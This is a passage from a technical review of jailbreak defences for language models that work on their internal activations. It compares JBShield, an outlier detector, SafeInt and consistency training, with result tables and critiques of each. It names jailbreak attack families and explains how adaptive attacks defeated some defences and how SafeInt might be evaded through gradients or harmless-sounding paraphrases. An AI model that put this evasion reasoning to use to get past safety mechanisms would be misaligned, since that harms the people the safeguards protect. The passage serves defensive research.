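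Detection accuracy averaged 0.95, and the F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, averaged 0.94. The lowest accuracy was 0.77, for PAIR on Llama-3-8B. Using the two directions helped considerably, since the F1 score was only 0.62 when the researchers instead compared each prompt's whole activation with the average harmful and harmless activations.

The harmless prompts in these tests were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, without jailbreak wrappers. A detector could do well by detecting the wrapper alone, so the 0.95 figure is not evidence that JBShield can tell a harmful role-play from a harmless one. Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless content inside AutoDAN wrappers, and JBShield flagged most of it on two of the five models.

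JBShield's accuracy may also not be comparable with the figures reported for other detectors. Several of them scored 0.00 against some attacks, although half the test prompts were supposedly harmless, and a detector that never flagged anything would score 0.5 on such a test. Their figures therefore look like the share of jailbreaks they caught, not their accuracy. Llama Guard, the best of them, averaged 0.62. If it caught 62% of the jailbreaks and raised no false alarms, its accuracy on a balanced test would be 0.81.

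In the main test of the correction, the average attack success rate fell from 61% to a reported 2%, although the individual attack results average closer to 3%. The table gives each model's average over the nine attacks, along with results for JBShield without one of its two steps.

| Model | No defence | JBShield | Without the toxic step | Without the jailbreak step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 10% | 39% | 30% |
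| Vicuna-7B | 69% | 3% | 9% | 13% |
| Vicuna-13B | 64% | 0% | 2% | 17% |
| Llama-2-7B | 44% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49% | 0% | 6% | 3% |

Both steps help on every model. The jailbreak step matters more on Vicuna-13B, and the toxic step matters somewhat more on Mistral-7B. On the two Llama models, either step alone stops most of the attacks. A low attack success rate on the Llama models is therefore not good evidence that JBShield has undone the wrapper's effect, since making the prompt look more harmful is nearly enough to produce it.

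Mistral-7B was the hardest model to protect. With the full defence, GCG still succeeded 36% of the time and the social media prompts 24%. Oddly, GCG succeeded only 20% of the time when either step was removed. Most of these rates come from about 50 prompts, so chance could account for much of that difference.

For GCG, SAA, AutoDAN, PAIR and DrAttack, the researchers generated new prompts against the defended model. They judged the Zulu and Base64 answers by hand and the rest with SORRY-Bench, a language model trained to recognise compliance with unsafe requests. SORRY-Bench mostly agreed well with human labels, but its F1 score on the social media prompts was as low as 0.52, for Vicuna-7B. This makes the success rates for those prompts less reliable.

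Zhang, Zhai and colleagues published JBShield at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The conference's reviewers of code and data gave the paper a badge for reproduced results, so at least some of its results have been checked independently.

### The cost on ordinary prompts

Because JBShield edits only the prompts it flags, it has little effect on ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues report that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell by less than 2%. Processing a benign prompt took about 0.032 seconds with JBShield and 0.033 without it, and the defence added no tokens to the prompt.

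OR-Bench-Hard-1K is a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The detector wrongly flagged 6% of them on Mistral-7B, 4% on Vicuna-7B and none on the other three models. These rates are much lower than the 18.9% over-refusal rate in Bergman's experiment, but the two tests used different prompts, and Bergman counted refusals instead of flags. OR-Bench's prompts, like XSTest's, are not wrapped in a jailbreak, so these results give little information about the jailbreak threshold.

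### One direction for each attack family

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, point out a practical problem with the detection results. JBShield uses a separate jailbreak direction and layer for each family of attacks, so its user must know which family a prompt belongs to before testing it. Researchers know the family in an experiment because they made the prompt, but a deployed service receives prompts without such labels.

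A service could run all nine versions of the detector and flag a prompt if any of them did, but this would produce more false alarms. If each version wrongly flagged a different 2% of harmless prompts, together they would flag 18%. The real figure would probably be lower, because the versions can share a toxic threshold and would often make the same mistakes. The service would also have to decide which jailbreak direction to subtract when several versions flagged a prompt.

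A direction calibrated on one attack might also work for many others. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B by calibrating the detector on one attack and testing it on another. Accuracy was above 0.84 in most combinations, and for AutoDAN, Zulu and Base64 it was above 0.90 whichever attack they had calibrated on. The main exception was Puzzler, where the F1 score fell below 0.2, mostly because of false alarms. These results agree with Ball and colleagues' finding that a vector from one type of jailbreak usually stops other types. JBShield's assumption that the attack family is known may therefore matter less than it first appears, but its main results come from directions calibrated and tested on the same attack, and the transfer test covered only detection on one model.

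Adding calibration examples does not always improve accuracy. On Mistral-7B, going from 10 to 30 examples raised accuracy on PAIR from 0.55 to 0.84. On the social media prompts, going from 10 to 50 examples lowered accuracy from 0.90 to 0.81. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, but larger samples normally reduce it. These prompts come from many writers and use many kinds of wrapper, so a single direction may describe them poorly.

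Derya and Sunar also describe the correction differently from the original paper. In their account, JBShield adds the toxic vector whenever the toxic score is high and subtracts the jailbreak vector whenever the jailbreak score is high, without requiring both scores to be high. JBShield could then edit the activations for a harmless role-play prompt even after the detector had cleared it.

Zhang and colleagues tested three adaptive attacks of their own. They report average success rates of 4.0% for a GCG-based attack and 0.4% for the other two. However, their results for one of those two, the AutoDAN-based attack, average 3.6% because it succeeded 18% of the time on Vicuna-7B. Derya and Sunar report that a stronger adaptive attack defeated JBShield on Llama-3-8B, where the original tests had recorded no successes.

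### Looking for outliers instead

Derya and Sunar built a replacement detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), that uses no jailbreak examples. It starts with a difference-of-means refusal direction at each of layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3-8B. For a new prompt, it computes the cosine similarity between each direction and the activation of each of the last five tokens at that layer. This gives 15 values, which they call a fingerprint.

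RTV then measures how unusual the fingerprint is. With one reading, the natural measure is the number of standard deviations from the average. If harmless prompts average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a reading of 0.20 is five standard deviations away. The Mahalanobis distance extends this idea to several readings:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the fingerprint, μ is the average fingerprint of a reference group, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and which readings rise and fall together. RTV computes one distance to the harmless prompts and another to the plain harmful prompts, and keeps the smaller:

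score = min(d_harmless, d_harmful)

A prompt gets a high score only if it resembles neither group. Plain harmful requests should get low scores, and RTV lets them through for the model to refuse. The threshold is the score that 95% of the calibration prompts fall below, so the intended false alarm rate is 5%.

In the main test, RTV flagged all 164 prompts from the adaptive attack that had defeated JBShield. The area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing, was 0.99. RTV's false alarm rate was 7% on harmless prompts and 3% on plain harmful ones. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, detection fell to 81%.

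Reading several tokens seems to matter more than reading several layers, at least against this attack. Using layer 18 alone with all five tokens detected 97.6% of the attack prompts, while using all three layers with only the last token detected 92.7%. These comparisons, which are Derya and Sunar's own, give only modest support to their decision to credit the use of several layers.

The paper also makes an error in presenting the readings. It defines the refusal direction as harmful minus harmless, so harmful prompts must on average lie further along it. The reported readings are positive for harmless prompts and negative for harmful ones, so the researchers probably subtracted in the opposite order. This would not change which prompts RTV flags, because reversing the sign of every reading leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged.

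RTV did less well on some ordinary attacks. In a test with 50 prompts from each of the nine attacks in the JBShield study, it flagged every SAA, DrAttack, Puzzler, Zulu and Base64 prompt and 96% of the social media prompts. It flagged 88% of the GCG prompts, 72% of the AutoDAN prompts and only 58% of the PAIR prompts. JBShield's accuracies on those last three attacks were 98%, 97% and 77%, but these figures come from the original paper, where the test included harmless prompts and JBShield relied on examples of each attack.

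RTV is an outlier detector, so it may do poorly on PAIR because the activations of PAIR's paraphrased requests stay close to those of harmless prompts. Zulu and Base64 prompts are easy to flag because they look unlike anything in the English calibration data. For the same reason, RTV might flag a harmless question in Zulu, or an unusual but innocent role-play. Derya and Sunar did not test such cases, as they measured false alarms only on Alpaca instructions and plain harmful requests from HarmBench. Unlike JBShield, RTV does not try to separate the wrapper from the request, and it does not change the activations.

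Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of prompts and took about 13 times as many optimisation steps as the attack on JBShield. This is a more demanding test than most activation-based defences have faced, but it covered only one model and one type of attack, which appends a suffix to the request. Other researchers have bypassed detectors that apply the Mahalanobis distance to raw activations by altering the model's input vectors directly. Derya and Sunar leave open whether RTV would withstand such attacks. Some attackers would not need to adapt to RTV at all, since 42% of the PAIR prompts already passed the detector.

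## How SafeInt learns to move jailbreak representations

JBShield and Bergman's experiment both compute a direction from example prompts and move activations a fixed distance along it. *SafeInt* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the correction. It inserts a small adjustable edit into the middle of a model and tunes that edit until harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak prompts produce activations like those of plain harmful requests. The model's own weights don't change.

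### Telling three kinds of prompt apart

Wu and colleagues first checked whether they could use activations to distinguish wrapped harmful prompts, plain harmful prompts and harmless ones. They collected 128 training prompts of each kind. The wrapped prompts were requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions, with GCG suffixes. The plain harmful prompts came from two other collections, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca. At every layer of four chat models, they trained a logistic regression classifier on the last token's activation to assign a probability to each of the three classes.

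On new prompts of the same kinds, the classifiers were more than 95% accurate from the 10th or 11th layer onward in all four models. The researchers then replaced the jailbreak prompts in the test set with an equal mix from GCG, AutoDAN and DeepInception, although the only jailbreaks in training came from GCG. Accuracy stayed above 90% in most layers of Qwen-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. In Vicuna-7B it passed 90% mainly in the middle layers. Wu and colleagues conclude that different attacks affect the activations consistently, especially in the middle of the network.

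This evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The second test set had 450 prompts, but only 100 came from AutoDAN or DeepInception. A classifier could get 45 of those 100 wrong and still reach 90% if it made no other mistakes. The wrapped and plain harmful requests also came from different collections, so the classifiers may have learned something about the phrasing of AdvBench requests. The pattern also may not hold in newer models. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plots activations from Llama-3.1-8B and shows attack families in different regions, some overlapping with benign prompts.

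### An edit to four coordinates

SafeInt edits the last token's activation h at layer 12:

h′ = h + Uᵀ(f(h) − Uh)

In the 7-billion-parameter models that Wu and colleagues used, h has 4,096 numbers. U is a matrix with r rows, each of which is a direction in activation space. The rows are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is at right angles to the others. Wu and colleagues set r to 4. The parts of the formula then work as follows:

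- Uh is a list of four dot products, which give the position of h along each of the four directions.
- f(h) is a list of four new positions. In their preprint, Wu and colleagues write it as f(h) = Wh + b, where W is a matrix of the same shape as U and b is a list of four constants.
- f(h) − Uh is the distance to move along each direction.
- Uᵀ converts those four distances back into a vector of 4,096 numbers, which the edit adds to h.

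Training sets U, W and b. Because the rows of U are orthonormal, multiplying U by Uᵀ gives the identity matrix, and so

Uh′ = Uh + (f(h) − Uh) = f(h)

After the edit, h's positions along the four directions are exactly those f specifies. The part of h at right angles to all four directions does not change. If the directions were not at right angles to each other, moving h along one would also shift its position along another.

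Projection and steering are special cases of this formula. In the earlier example, h = (2, 1) and U has the single row (0.6, 0.8), so Uh = 2. If f(h) = 0, the edit gives (0.8, −0.6), the same result as projecting the direction out. If f(h) = Uh + 3, it gives (3.8, 3.4), the same result as steering with a strength of 3. If f(h) = Uh, the edit leaves h unchanged.

The learned version is more flexible because f can depend on the whole activation. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first controlling refusal and the second indicating a wrapper. Let U = (1, 0) and f(h) = h₁ + 2h₂. A plain prompt at (1, 0) stays there, while a wrapped prompt at (1, 3) moves to (7, 3). The edit measures the wrapper along one direction and applies the correction along another, so it needs no separate detector. Unlike JBShield, it has no threshold, and a prompt with half the wrapper signal gets half the correction.

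The formula comes from LoReFT, which *ReFT* (2024) introduced as a cheap way of adapting a model to tasks such as arithmetic and commonsense reasoning. LoReFT in turn modifies an interpretability experiment in which researchers copy part of one prompt's activation, s, into another's:

h′ = h + Uᵀ(Us − Uh)

If s came from the plain version of a wrapped request, this operation would restore the plain request's values along the chosen directions. A deployed defence does not have the plain version, so SafeInt has to predict suitable values from the wrapped prompt alone.

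The whole edit has 32,772 adjustable numbers, and Wu and colleagues could train it in a few minutes. They used four directions, which is a common choice. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that earlier work found edits of this type are often effective with four or more.

### Training toward refused requests

The edit acts at layer 12, but most of the training objective concerns later layers. Wu and colleagues score the activations in roughly the second half of the network for Vicuna, and only in the final layer for Llama-2, which had more safety training. Checking later layers makes sense because the edit changes only the last token. Attention after layer 12 still draws on the unedited vectors of earlier tokens, including those of the wrapper, and could reverse the correction.

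The objective has three parts. A classifier loss uses the classifiers from the preliminary test. At each scored layer it is

L_cls = −mean log P(edited wrapped harmful) − mean log P(edited plain harmful)

where P is the probability that the classifier gives to the plain harmful class. A prompt with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the average, and a prompt with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.30. To lower this loss, the edit must make wrapped prompts look like plain harmful ones to the classifier, without making the plain ones look like anything else.

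The classifiers learned from only 384 prompts, so their boundary between classes may differ from the one that matters inside the model. Wu and colleagues therefore add a contrastive loss, which compares activations directly:

L_ct = −log [exp(sim(q, k⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(q, k)/τ)]

Here q is the edited activation of a wrapped prompt, k⁺ is the activation of a plain harmful prompt, and sim is cosine similarity. The sum covers plain harmful prompts, harmless prompts and the wrapped prompts before editing. The loss is low when q is much closer to the plain harmful prompts than to the other two groups. The constant τ is 0.1, which magnifies small differences in similarity. For example, with one plain harmful prompt at a similarity of 0.8 and one harmless prompt at 0.6, the loss is 0.13. If the two similarities are swapped, the loss is 2.13.

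A reconstruction loss keeps other prompts where they were:

L_recon = MSE(harmless, edited harmless) + MSE(plain harmful, edited plain harmful)

MSE is the mean squared difference between two sets of activations. The total adds the classifier and contrastive losses over all the scored layers and weights the two sides:

L = α · Σ(L_cls + L_ct) + β · L_recon

Wu and colleagues set α to 0.001 and β to 0.01 or 0.1.

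None of these terms compares a wrapped request with its plain version, and the data contain no such pairs. The target is the whole group of plain harmful prompts, which Wu and colleagues call the rejection region. A wrapped request about robbing a bank could end up among plain requests about malware and get as low a loss as it would next to the plain request about the bank. Activation consistency training, by contrast, uses matched wrapped and plain prompts. Moving a wrapped request into the rejection region may be enough to produce a refusal, but a low loss does not show that SafeInt has recovered the request.

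The name "rejection region" also implies that the model refuses every request in it. This is only roughly true for Vicuna, which gave harmful answers to 4 of 50 plain AdvBench requests when undefended.

The losses also don't depend on what the model writes. Unlike HARC, SafeInt includes no training on written refusals, so if a model with SafeInt refuses more wrapped requests, the cause must be where the edit moved the activations.

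### Success rates for each attack

Wu and colleagues tested SafeInt on 50 AdvBench requests that they had not used in training and 50 requests from JailbreakBench. They used five of the attacks already described and a sixth that translates each request into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean or Thai. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the answers contained relevant harmful content. The table gives the attack success rates for Vicuna-7B.

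| Attack | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, SafeInt | JailbreakBench, no defence | JailbreakBench, SafeInt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 90% | 0% | 74% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 82% | 2% | 76% | 4% |
| DeepInception | 64% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| PAIR | 54% | 2% | 42% | 2% |
| TAP | 84% | 8% | 66% | 4% |
| Translation | 30% | 4% | 30% | 8% |

SafeInt learned only from GCG suffixes, so the other five rows show how well the correction transfers. AutoDAN and PAIR are the most informative tests because their wrappers read as ordinary prose, unlike GCG suffixes. Activation Boundary Defense, which Gao and colleagues also tuned on GCG, transferred much less well. In a test with 50 requests, Vicuna-7B with that defence refused 44% of AutoDAN prompts and 76% of PAIR prompts, while Vicuna with SafeInt refused 98% and 94%. Both studies counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, but they used their own prompts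 and phrase lists, so the comparison is rough. The gap is still large. One plausible reason is that Activation Boundary Defense only trims unusually large values, while SafeInt can learn directions that affect refusal.

The transfer also agrees with Ball and colleagues' finding that a vector computed from GCG prompts stopped other types of jailbreak. This suggests that wrappers as different as gibberish and fluent role-play share some effect, at least in Vicuna, which both studies used.

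Each test used only 50 requests, so small differences mean little. An attack with a true success rate of 6% would still fail on all 50 requests in about one test out of 20. The 8% for TAP is only four answers. SafeInt's overall advantage over other defences is better supported. Across both collections and all six attacks, 17 of 600 attacks succeeded against SafeInt, compared with 46 against SafeDecoding, the next best defence on Vicuna. SafeDecoding uses a second, specially trained model to adjust the choice of the first few tokens of the answer.

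The tests on Llama-2-7B are weaker evidence for SafeInt because the model already resisted most of the attacks. Without a defence, GCG and AutoDAN succeeded on about a third of the AdvBench requests, TAP on 10%, and the others on 2% or less. SafeInt reduced all of these rates to zero. A defence called ICD, which adds examples of refusal to the prompt, did the same but made the model's ordinary answers much worse.

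None of the six defences in the comparison edits activations, so the experiments don't show that learning a correction works better than computing one. A further experiment could test this by comparing SafeInt with a method that subtracts the average activation difference between wrapped and plain prompts, using the same training data and layer. Wu and colleagues also argue that earlier activation-based methods, including Activation Boundary Defense, are harder to use because their settings "cannot be automatically optimized". This is inaccurate for Activation Boundary Defense, since Gao and colleagues chose its settings with an automated search.

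Wu and colleagues also tried SafeInt on OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only some of its components. They placed the edit at layer 6 of 16 without searching for the best position. GCG's success rate fell from 86% to 0%, AutoDAN's from 88% to 4%, DeepInception's from 72% to 0% and translation's from 40% to 2%. These results show that the method does not depend on Vicuna's Llama design, but they did not test PAIR or TAP on OLMoE.

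### Effects on ordinary answers

A GPT model judged the quality of ordinary answers on two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, Vicuna's score fell from 5.21 to 5.09 with SafeInt and to 4.84 with SafeDecoding. On Just-Eval, which covers qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, its score fell from 4.11 to 4.06 with SafeInt and to 3.81 with SafeDecoding. Llama-2's scores hardly changed with SafeInt. Editing a vector takes about 49,000 multiplications, compared with billions for a pass through the model. Wu and colleagues found almost no effect on speed.

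They then removed parts of the training objective to see what each part did. The attack columns give success rates on the AdvBench requests with Vicuna.

| Version | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90% | 82% | 54% | 5.21 |
| SafeInt | 0% | 2% | 2% | 5.09 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 2% | 8% | 6% | 5.22 |
| Without the reconstruction loss | 2% | 12% | 8% | 4.09 |

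The reconstruction loss protects ordinary answers. Without it, editing only four directions lowered the MT-Bench score by a full point. The attacks also succeeded slightly more often without this loss, which is surprising because the edit was then free to move activations further. Wu and colleagues attribute this to excessive intervention, but the largest increase, for AutoDAN, was from one success to six, which could partly be chance.

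The contrastive loss seems to cause the small drop in MT-Bench score, because without it the score matched the undefended model's. It also prevented a few more attacks, but the classifier and reconstruction losses alone provided most of the protection. Wu and colleagues did not report a version without the classifier loss, so it is unclear whether the contrastive loss would have been enough by itself.

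The researchers also tried the edit at different layers between 10 and 20. Middle layers generally worked better than later ones, and attack success was lowest at layer 13. That was also the layer where Vicuna's classifiers had transferred best from GCG to other attacks, which supports the idea that SafeInt works by exploiting what the attacks have in common.

MT-Bench and Just-Eval can show that a defence makes answers worse in general, but they are poor tests of over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports experiments on language models that do not generate text strictly from left to right. With two defences, the models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions. But on XSTest, whose harmless questions sound dangerous, those defences raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points. Wu and colleagues included one of the two, Self-Reminder,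 in their own comparison, but they did not test SafeInt on XSTest.

### Attacks optimised against SafeInt

To test SafeInt against adaptive attacks, Wu and colleagues ran GCG and AutoDAN on Vicuna with SafeInt already in place. GCG succeeded on none of the requests from AdvBench or JailbreakBench. AutoDAN succeeded on none of the AdvBench requests and 6% of the JailbreakBench requests.

They attribute these failures to SafeInt working in a small subspace inside the model. In their view, an attacker cannot identify this subspace from the prompt or observable gradients, and would have to control specific components of the activation within it.

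This explanation conflicts with their own assumption that the attacker has access to the defended model. Such an attacker could read U, W and b directly. GCG would not even need to, because it works from gradients, and the edit is a simple linear function. A small change in h changes h′ by that amount multiplied by

I + Uᵀ(W − U)

where I is the identity matrix. A gradient computed through the defended model therefore contains information about U and W. AutoDAN's evolutionary search does not rely on gradients in this way, so it could find a weakness without any information about the subspace.

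The attacker may not need precise control either. The reconstruction loss trains SafeInt to leave the activations of plain harmless prompts unchanged, so an attacker could look for a wording that produces a similar activation and is therefore edited little. PAIR and TAP already paraphrase requests into more innocent language, and TAP had the highest success rate against SafeInt on the AdvBench requests. Wu and colleagues included neither in the adaptive tests.

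The attacks may also have been too weak. Ordinary AutoDAN prompts had succeeded on 2% of AdvBench requests and 4% of JailbreakBench requests, so optimising against SafeInt gained the attacker almost nothing. GCG and AutoDAN aim for a compliant opening to the answer, and neither includes a term for avoiding SafeInt's edit. A stronger test would reward prompts for keeping f(h) − Uh small and give the search more steps. JBShield gives reason for caution, because it also withstood its developers' adaptive attacks but not Derya and Sunar's stronger one.

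### Harmless requests inside a wrapper

The largest gap in the evidence concerns harmless prompts in jailbreak wrappers. Every wrapped prompt in the training data was harmful, and the safe prompts were plain Alpaca instructions. SafeInt could therefore meet its objective by treating any wrapper as a sign of harm. The reconstruction loss would not penalise this, because it is never computed on harmless wrapped prompts.

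The form of the edit makes the problem more serious. Let δ(h) = f(h) − Uh be the correction for an activation h. After successful training, δ should be close to zero for plain prompts, both harmless and harmful, and should have some larger value s for wrapped harmful ones. Now suppose that a wrapper adds the same vector to any request. A harmless request in a wrapper then has the activation

harmless + (wrapped harmful − plain harmful)

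Because f is linear apart from its constants, so is δ, and the correction for this prompt is

δ(harmless) + δ(wrapped harmful) − δ(plain harmful) ≈ 0 + s − 0 = s

SafeInt would thus apply the same correction to the harmless role-play as to the harmful one. The model might still answer the harmless one, since the correction leaves most of the activation unchanged and later layers could represent the request as harmless. But the correction was trained to move prompts' representations toward those of prompts the model refuses.

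Adding wrapped benign prompts to the safe set would be an obvious improvement, but it might not be enough. If wrappers added a constant vector, no choice of U, W and b could correct wrapped harmful prompts while leaving the other three groups unchanged. Real wrappers only approximate this, so a linear edit might be able to use some direction in which harmful role-plays differ from harmless ones. *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* instead describes a method that changes the representations themselves, simplifying the boundary between harmful and benign ones so that linear edits work better.

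SafeInt made translated harmful requests less likely to succeed, but Wu and colleagues did not test harmless questions in Thai or Korean, and the safe training prompts were in English. SafeInt might therefore refuse users more often simply because they write in one of those languages.

The main tests used Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, both from 2023. Wu and colleagues included Llama-3-8B in the classifier tests but did not report how well SafeInt defends it. They observed that a trained edit could be moved to a related model without retraining, but they describe this as preliminary and did not study it in depth.

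## How activation consistency training matches wrapped and plain prompts

SafeInt moves wrapped harmful requests toward a group of plain ones. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead gives each wrapped prompt its own target: the activations that the same model computes for the same request without the wrapper. ACT also changes the model's weights, so activations don't need to be edited after training. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and compared it with a simpler one that trains on the text of the answer.

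### Copying activations from the plain prompt

Irpan and colleagues first tested whether matching activations would reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. The wrapper was a remark that suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They ran Gemma 2 2B on the plain question, recorded its activations at every layer and token, and wrote them over the activations for the wrapped question. The model then resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the change. Overwriting layer 20 alone gave 65%, so ACT compares every layer.

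Activation patching needs the plain prompt every time the model runs, but a deployed defence has only the wrapped one. Activation consistency training (ACT) needs the plain prompt only during training. Afterwards, the new weights have to produce activations close to those of the plain prompt from the wrapped prompt alone.

### Building the pairs

For jailbreaks, the plain prompts were harmful instructions from HarmBench, a standard test collection. The researchers wrapped each one in several ways, such as adding a role-play, adding adversarial prefixes and suffixes, or hiding the request in a long list of harmless ones. They ran each model on both versions and kept a pair only if the model refused the plain request and answered the wrapped one. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model.

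The filter is essential because consistency training copies the model's behaviour on the plain request to the wrapped one. If the model had answered a plain harmful request, training on that pair would have taught it to answer the wrapped version too.

### The activation loss

ACT minimises the average squared distance between the two sets of activations:

L_ACT = mean over t and l of ‖h_θ,t,l(wrapped) − h_init,t,l(plain)‖²

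Here h_θ,t,l is the residual stream at token t and layer l under the weights being trained, and h_init,t,l is the same quantity under the original weights. If the residual stream is (2, 1) for the wrapped prompt and (5, 1) for the plain one, the squared distance between them is 9.

The activations on the plain prompt serve as a fixed target. They are always computed with the original weights, and no gradient passes through them. Without this restriction, training could lower the loss by moving the plain prompt's activations toward those of the wrapped prompt, which would weaken the model's defences.

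The average covers all layers, but only the longest run of tokens that ends both prompts. Irpan and colleagues limited it this way because comparing every token position made training unstable in early experiments. If a role-play instruction comes before the words "how to rob a bank", the shared ending contains those five words and the closing markers of the chat template. In the wrapped prompt, the five words can attend to the role-play instruction, and the loss penalises any change this makes to their activations.

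However, only the closing markers match if the attacker adds "Remember to stay in character" after the request, or if the prompt rewords the request, as PAIR prompts do. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the template mainly reflect whether the model will refuse. For these wrappers, ACT may therefore teach the model to restore its refusal more than to recover the request. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that restricting ACT to matching tokens weakens it against jailbreaks that add text at the end, although ACT still reduced their success.

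### A separate target for each request

Suppose the first number in an activation represents refusal and the second represents the topic. The plain request about robbing a bank is at (5, 1), a plain request about malware is at (5, 4), and the wrapped request about the bank is at (1, 1). Moving the wrapped request to (5, 4) would satisfy an objective based only on resemblance to refused requests, but ACT's loss there would still be 9, and it would reach zero only at (5, 1). Comparing two prompts that contain the same request is also more exact, because a difference in topic can't be mistaken for an effect of the wrapper.

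Matched pairs could also keep the model from treating harmless role-plays as harmful. If the training data included a harmless request with and without a jailbreak wrapper, the loss would penalise the model for representing the wrapped version as harmful. Irpan and colleagues did not include such pairs because their filter kept only requests that the model refused.

An exact match is not always desirable, though. A model that processed a request for a film scene as a bare question would leave out the scene. Irpan and colleagues warn that models trained for consistency may learn to ignore too much of the prompt.

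### Training on the answer instead

The simpler method, Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT), comes from earlier work on sycophancy. The model, with its original weights, answers the plain prompt. Training then raises the probability of that answer y, token by token, when the model sees the wrapped prompt:

L_BCT = −mean over i of log P_θ(yᵢ | wrapped prompt, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

For the jailbreak pairs, the target response y is always a refusal. BCT doesn't compare activations, so the model can represent the wrapped prompt in any way that produces y. BCT also works with wrappers that share no words with the plain request.

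### BCT blocks more attacks

Irpan and colleagues trained four open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from Google. They measured attack success on 1,068 prompts that wrap ClearHarm requests and on 2,040 prompts from WildguardTest. They measured over-refusal on 86 XSTest questions and 105 harmless WildJailbreak prompts that imitate the style of jailbreaks. SafeInt's tests did not include wrapped benign prompts like those from WildJailbreak. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of harmless prompts that each model answered, both as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

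| Model | Training | ClearHarm attacks | WildguardTest attacks | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 54.4% | 39.2% | 69.8% | 95.2% |
| | ACT | 16.9% | 21.9% | 69.8% | 93.3% |
| | BCT | 2.1% | 16.8% | 67.4% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 71.3% | 44.4% | 74.4% | 93.3% |
| | ACT | 13.5% | 24.6% | 75.6% | 95.2% |
| | BCT | 3.5% | 17.4% | 72.1% | 90.5% |
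| Gemma 3 4B | None | 88.8% | 51.4% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| | ACT | 72.4% | 43.2% | 89.5% | 100.0% |
| | BCT | 33.7% | 20.3% | 86.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| | ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| | BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| | ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| | BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

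BCT works better than ACT against jailbreaks on every model and both sets of attacks. ACT cuts successful ClearHarm attacks by 69% and 81% on the two Gemma 2 models, but by only 18% to 26% on the three newer models.

ACT interferes less with answers to harmless prompts. On the Gemma models, it barely changed or slightly raised the answer rates. Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT teaches the model to recognise unsafe prompts with few false alarms but many misses. On Gemini, however, ACT lowered the answer rate on XSTest by about eight percentage points, or only seven questions. The drop could be chance, but it doesn't fit their conclusion that ACT has virtually no effect on benign refusals.

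BCT also caused its worst over-refusal on Gemini, which refused about a quarter of the wrapped benign prompts after training. Some other BCT settings caused less over-refusal but blocked fewer attacks. The researchers left out the harmless training examples that developers normally include to prevent over-refusal, and they expect adding them to help. Fine-tuning Gemini on answers from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a different trade-off: 11.2% of ClearHarm attacks succeeded, and the model answered 87.5% of the WildJailbreak prompts.

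These tests record whether the model refused, not how good its answers were. Irpan and colleagues report MMLU accuracy as a measure of general ability, but for ACT they tested this only after training against sycophancy.

| Model | Untrained | ACT, sycophancy | BCT, sycophancy | BCT, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 61.0% | 58.6% | 61.6% | not reported |
| Gemma 2 27B | 76.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% | not reported |
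| Gemma 3 4B | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% | 85.4% |

The changes are small except on Gemini, where accuracy after BCT on jailbreaks was about five points lower than the untrained model's. The last column comes from separate runs, so comparing it with the untrained models assumes that the test was the same.

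### Refusing without matching the activations

Irpan and colleagues measured the distance between the wrapped and plain prompts' activations in Gemma 3 4B on the sycophancy task. The distance grew during BCT, while ACT reduced it but hardly improved the BCT loss. At least in this task, a model can learn to give the plain prompt's answer without recovering its activations, and bringing the activations closer does not guarantee that answer.

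Training Gemini with both the ACT and BCT losses gave no advantage over BCT alone. Average attack success was 6.6% with both and 5.7% with BCT alone, and the model answered about 76% of harmless prompts in each case. The researchers suspect that the BCT loss dominated because they gave the ACT loss a very small weight.

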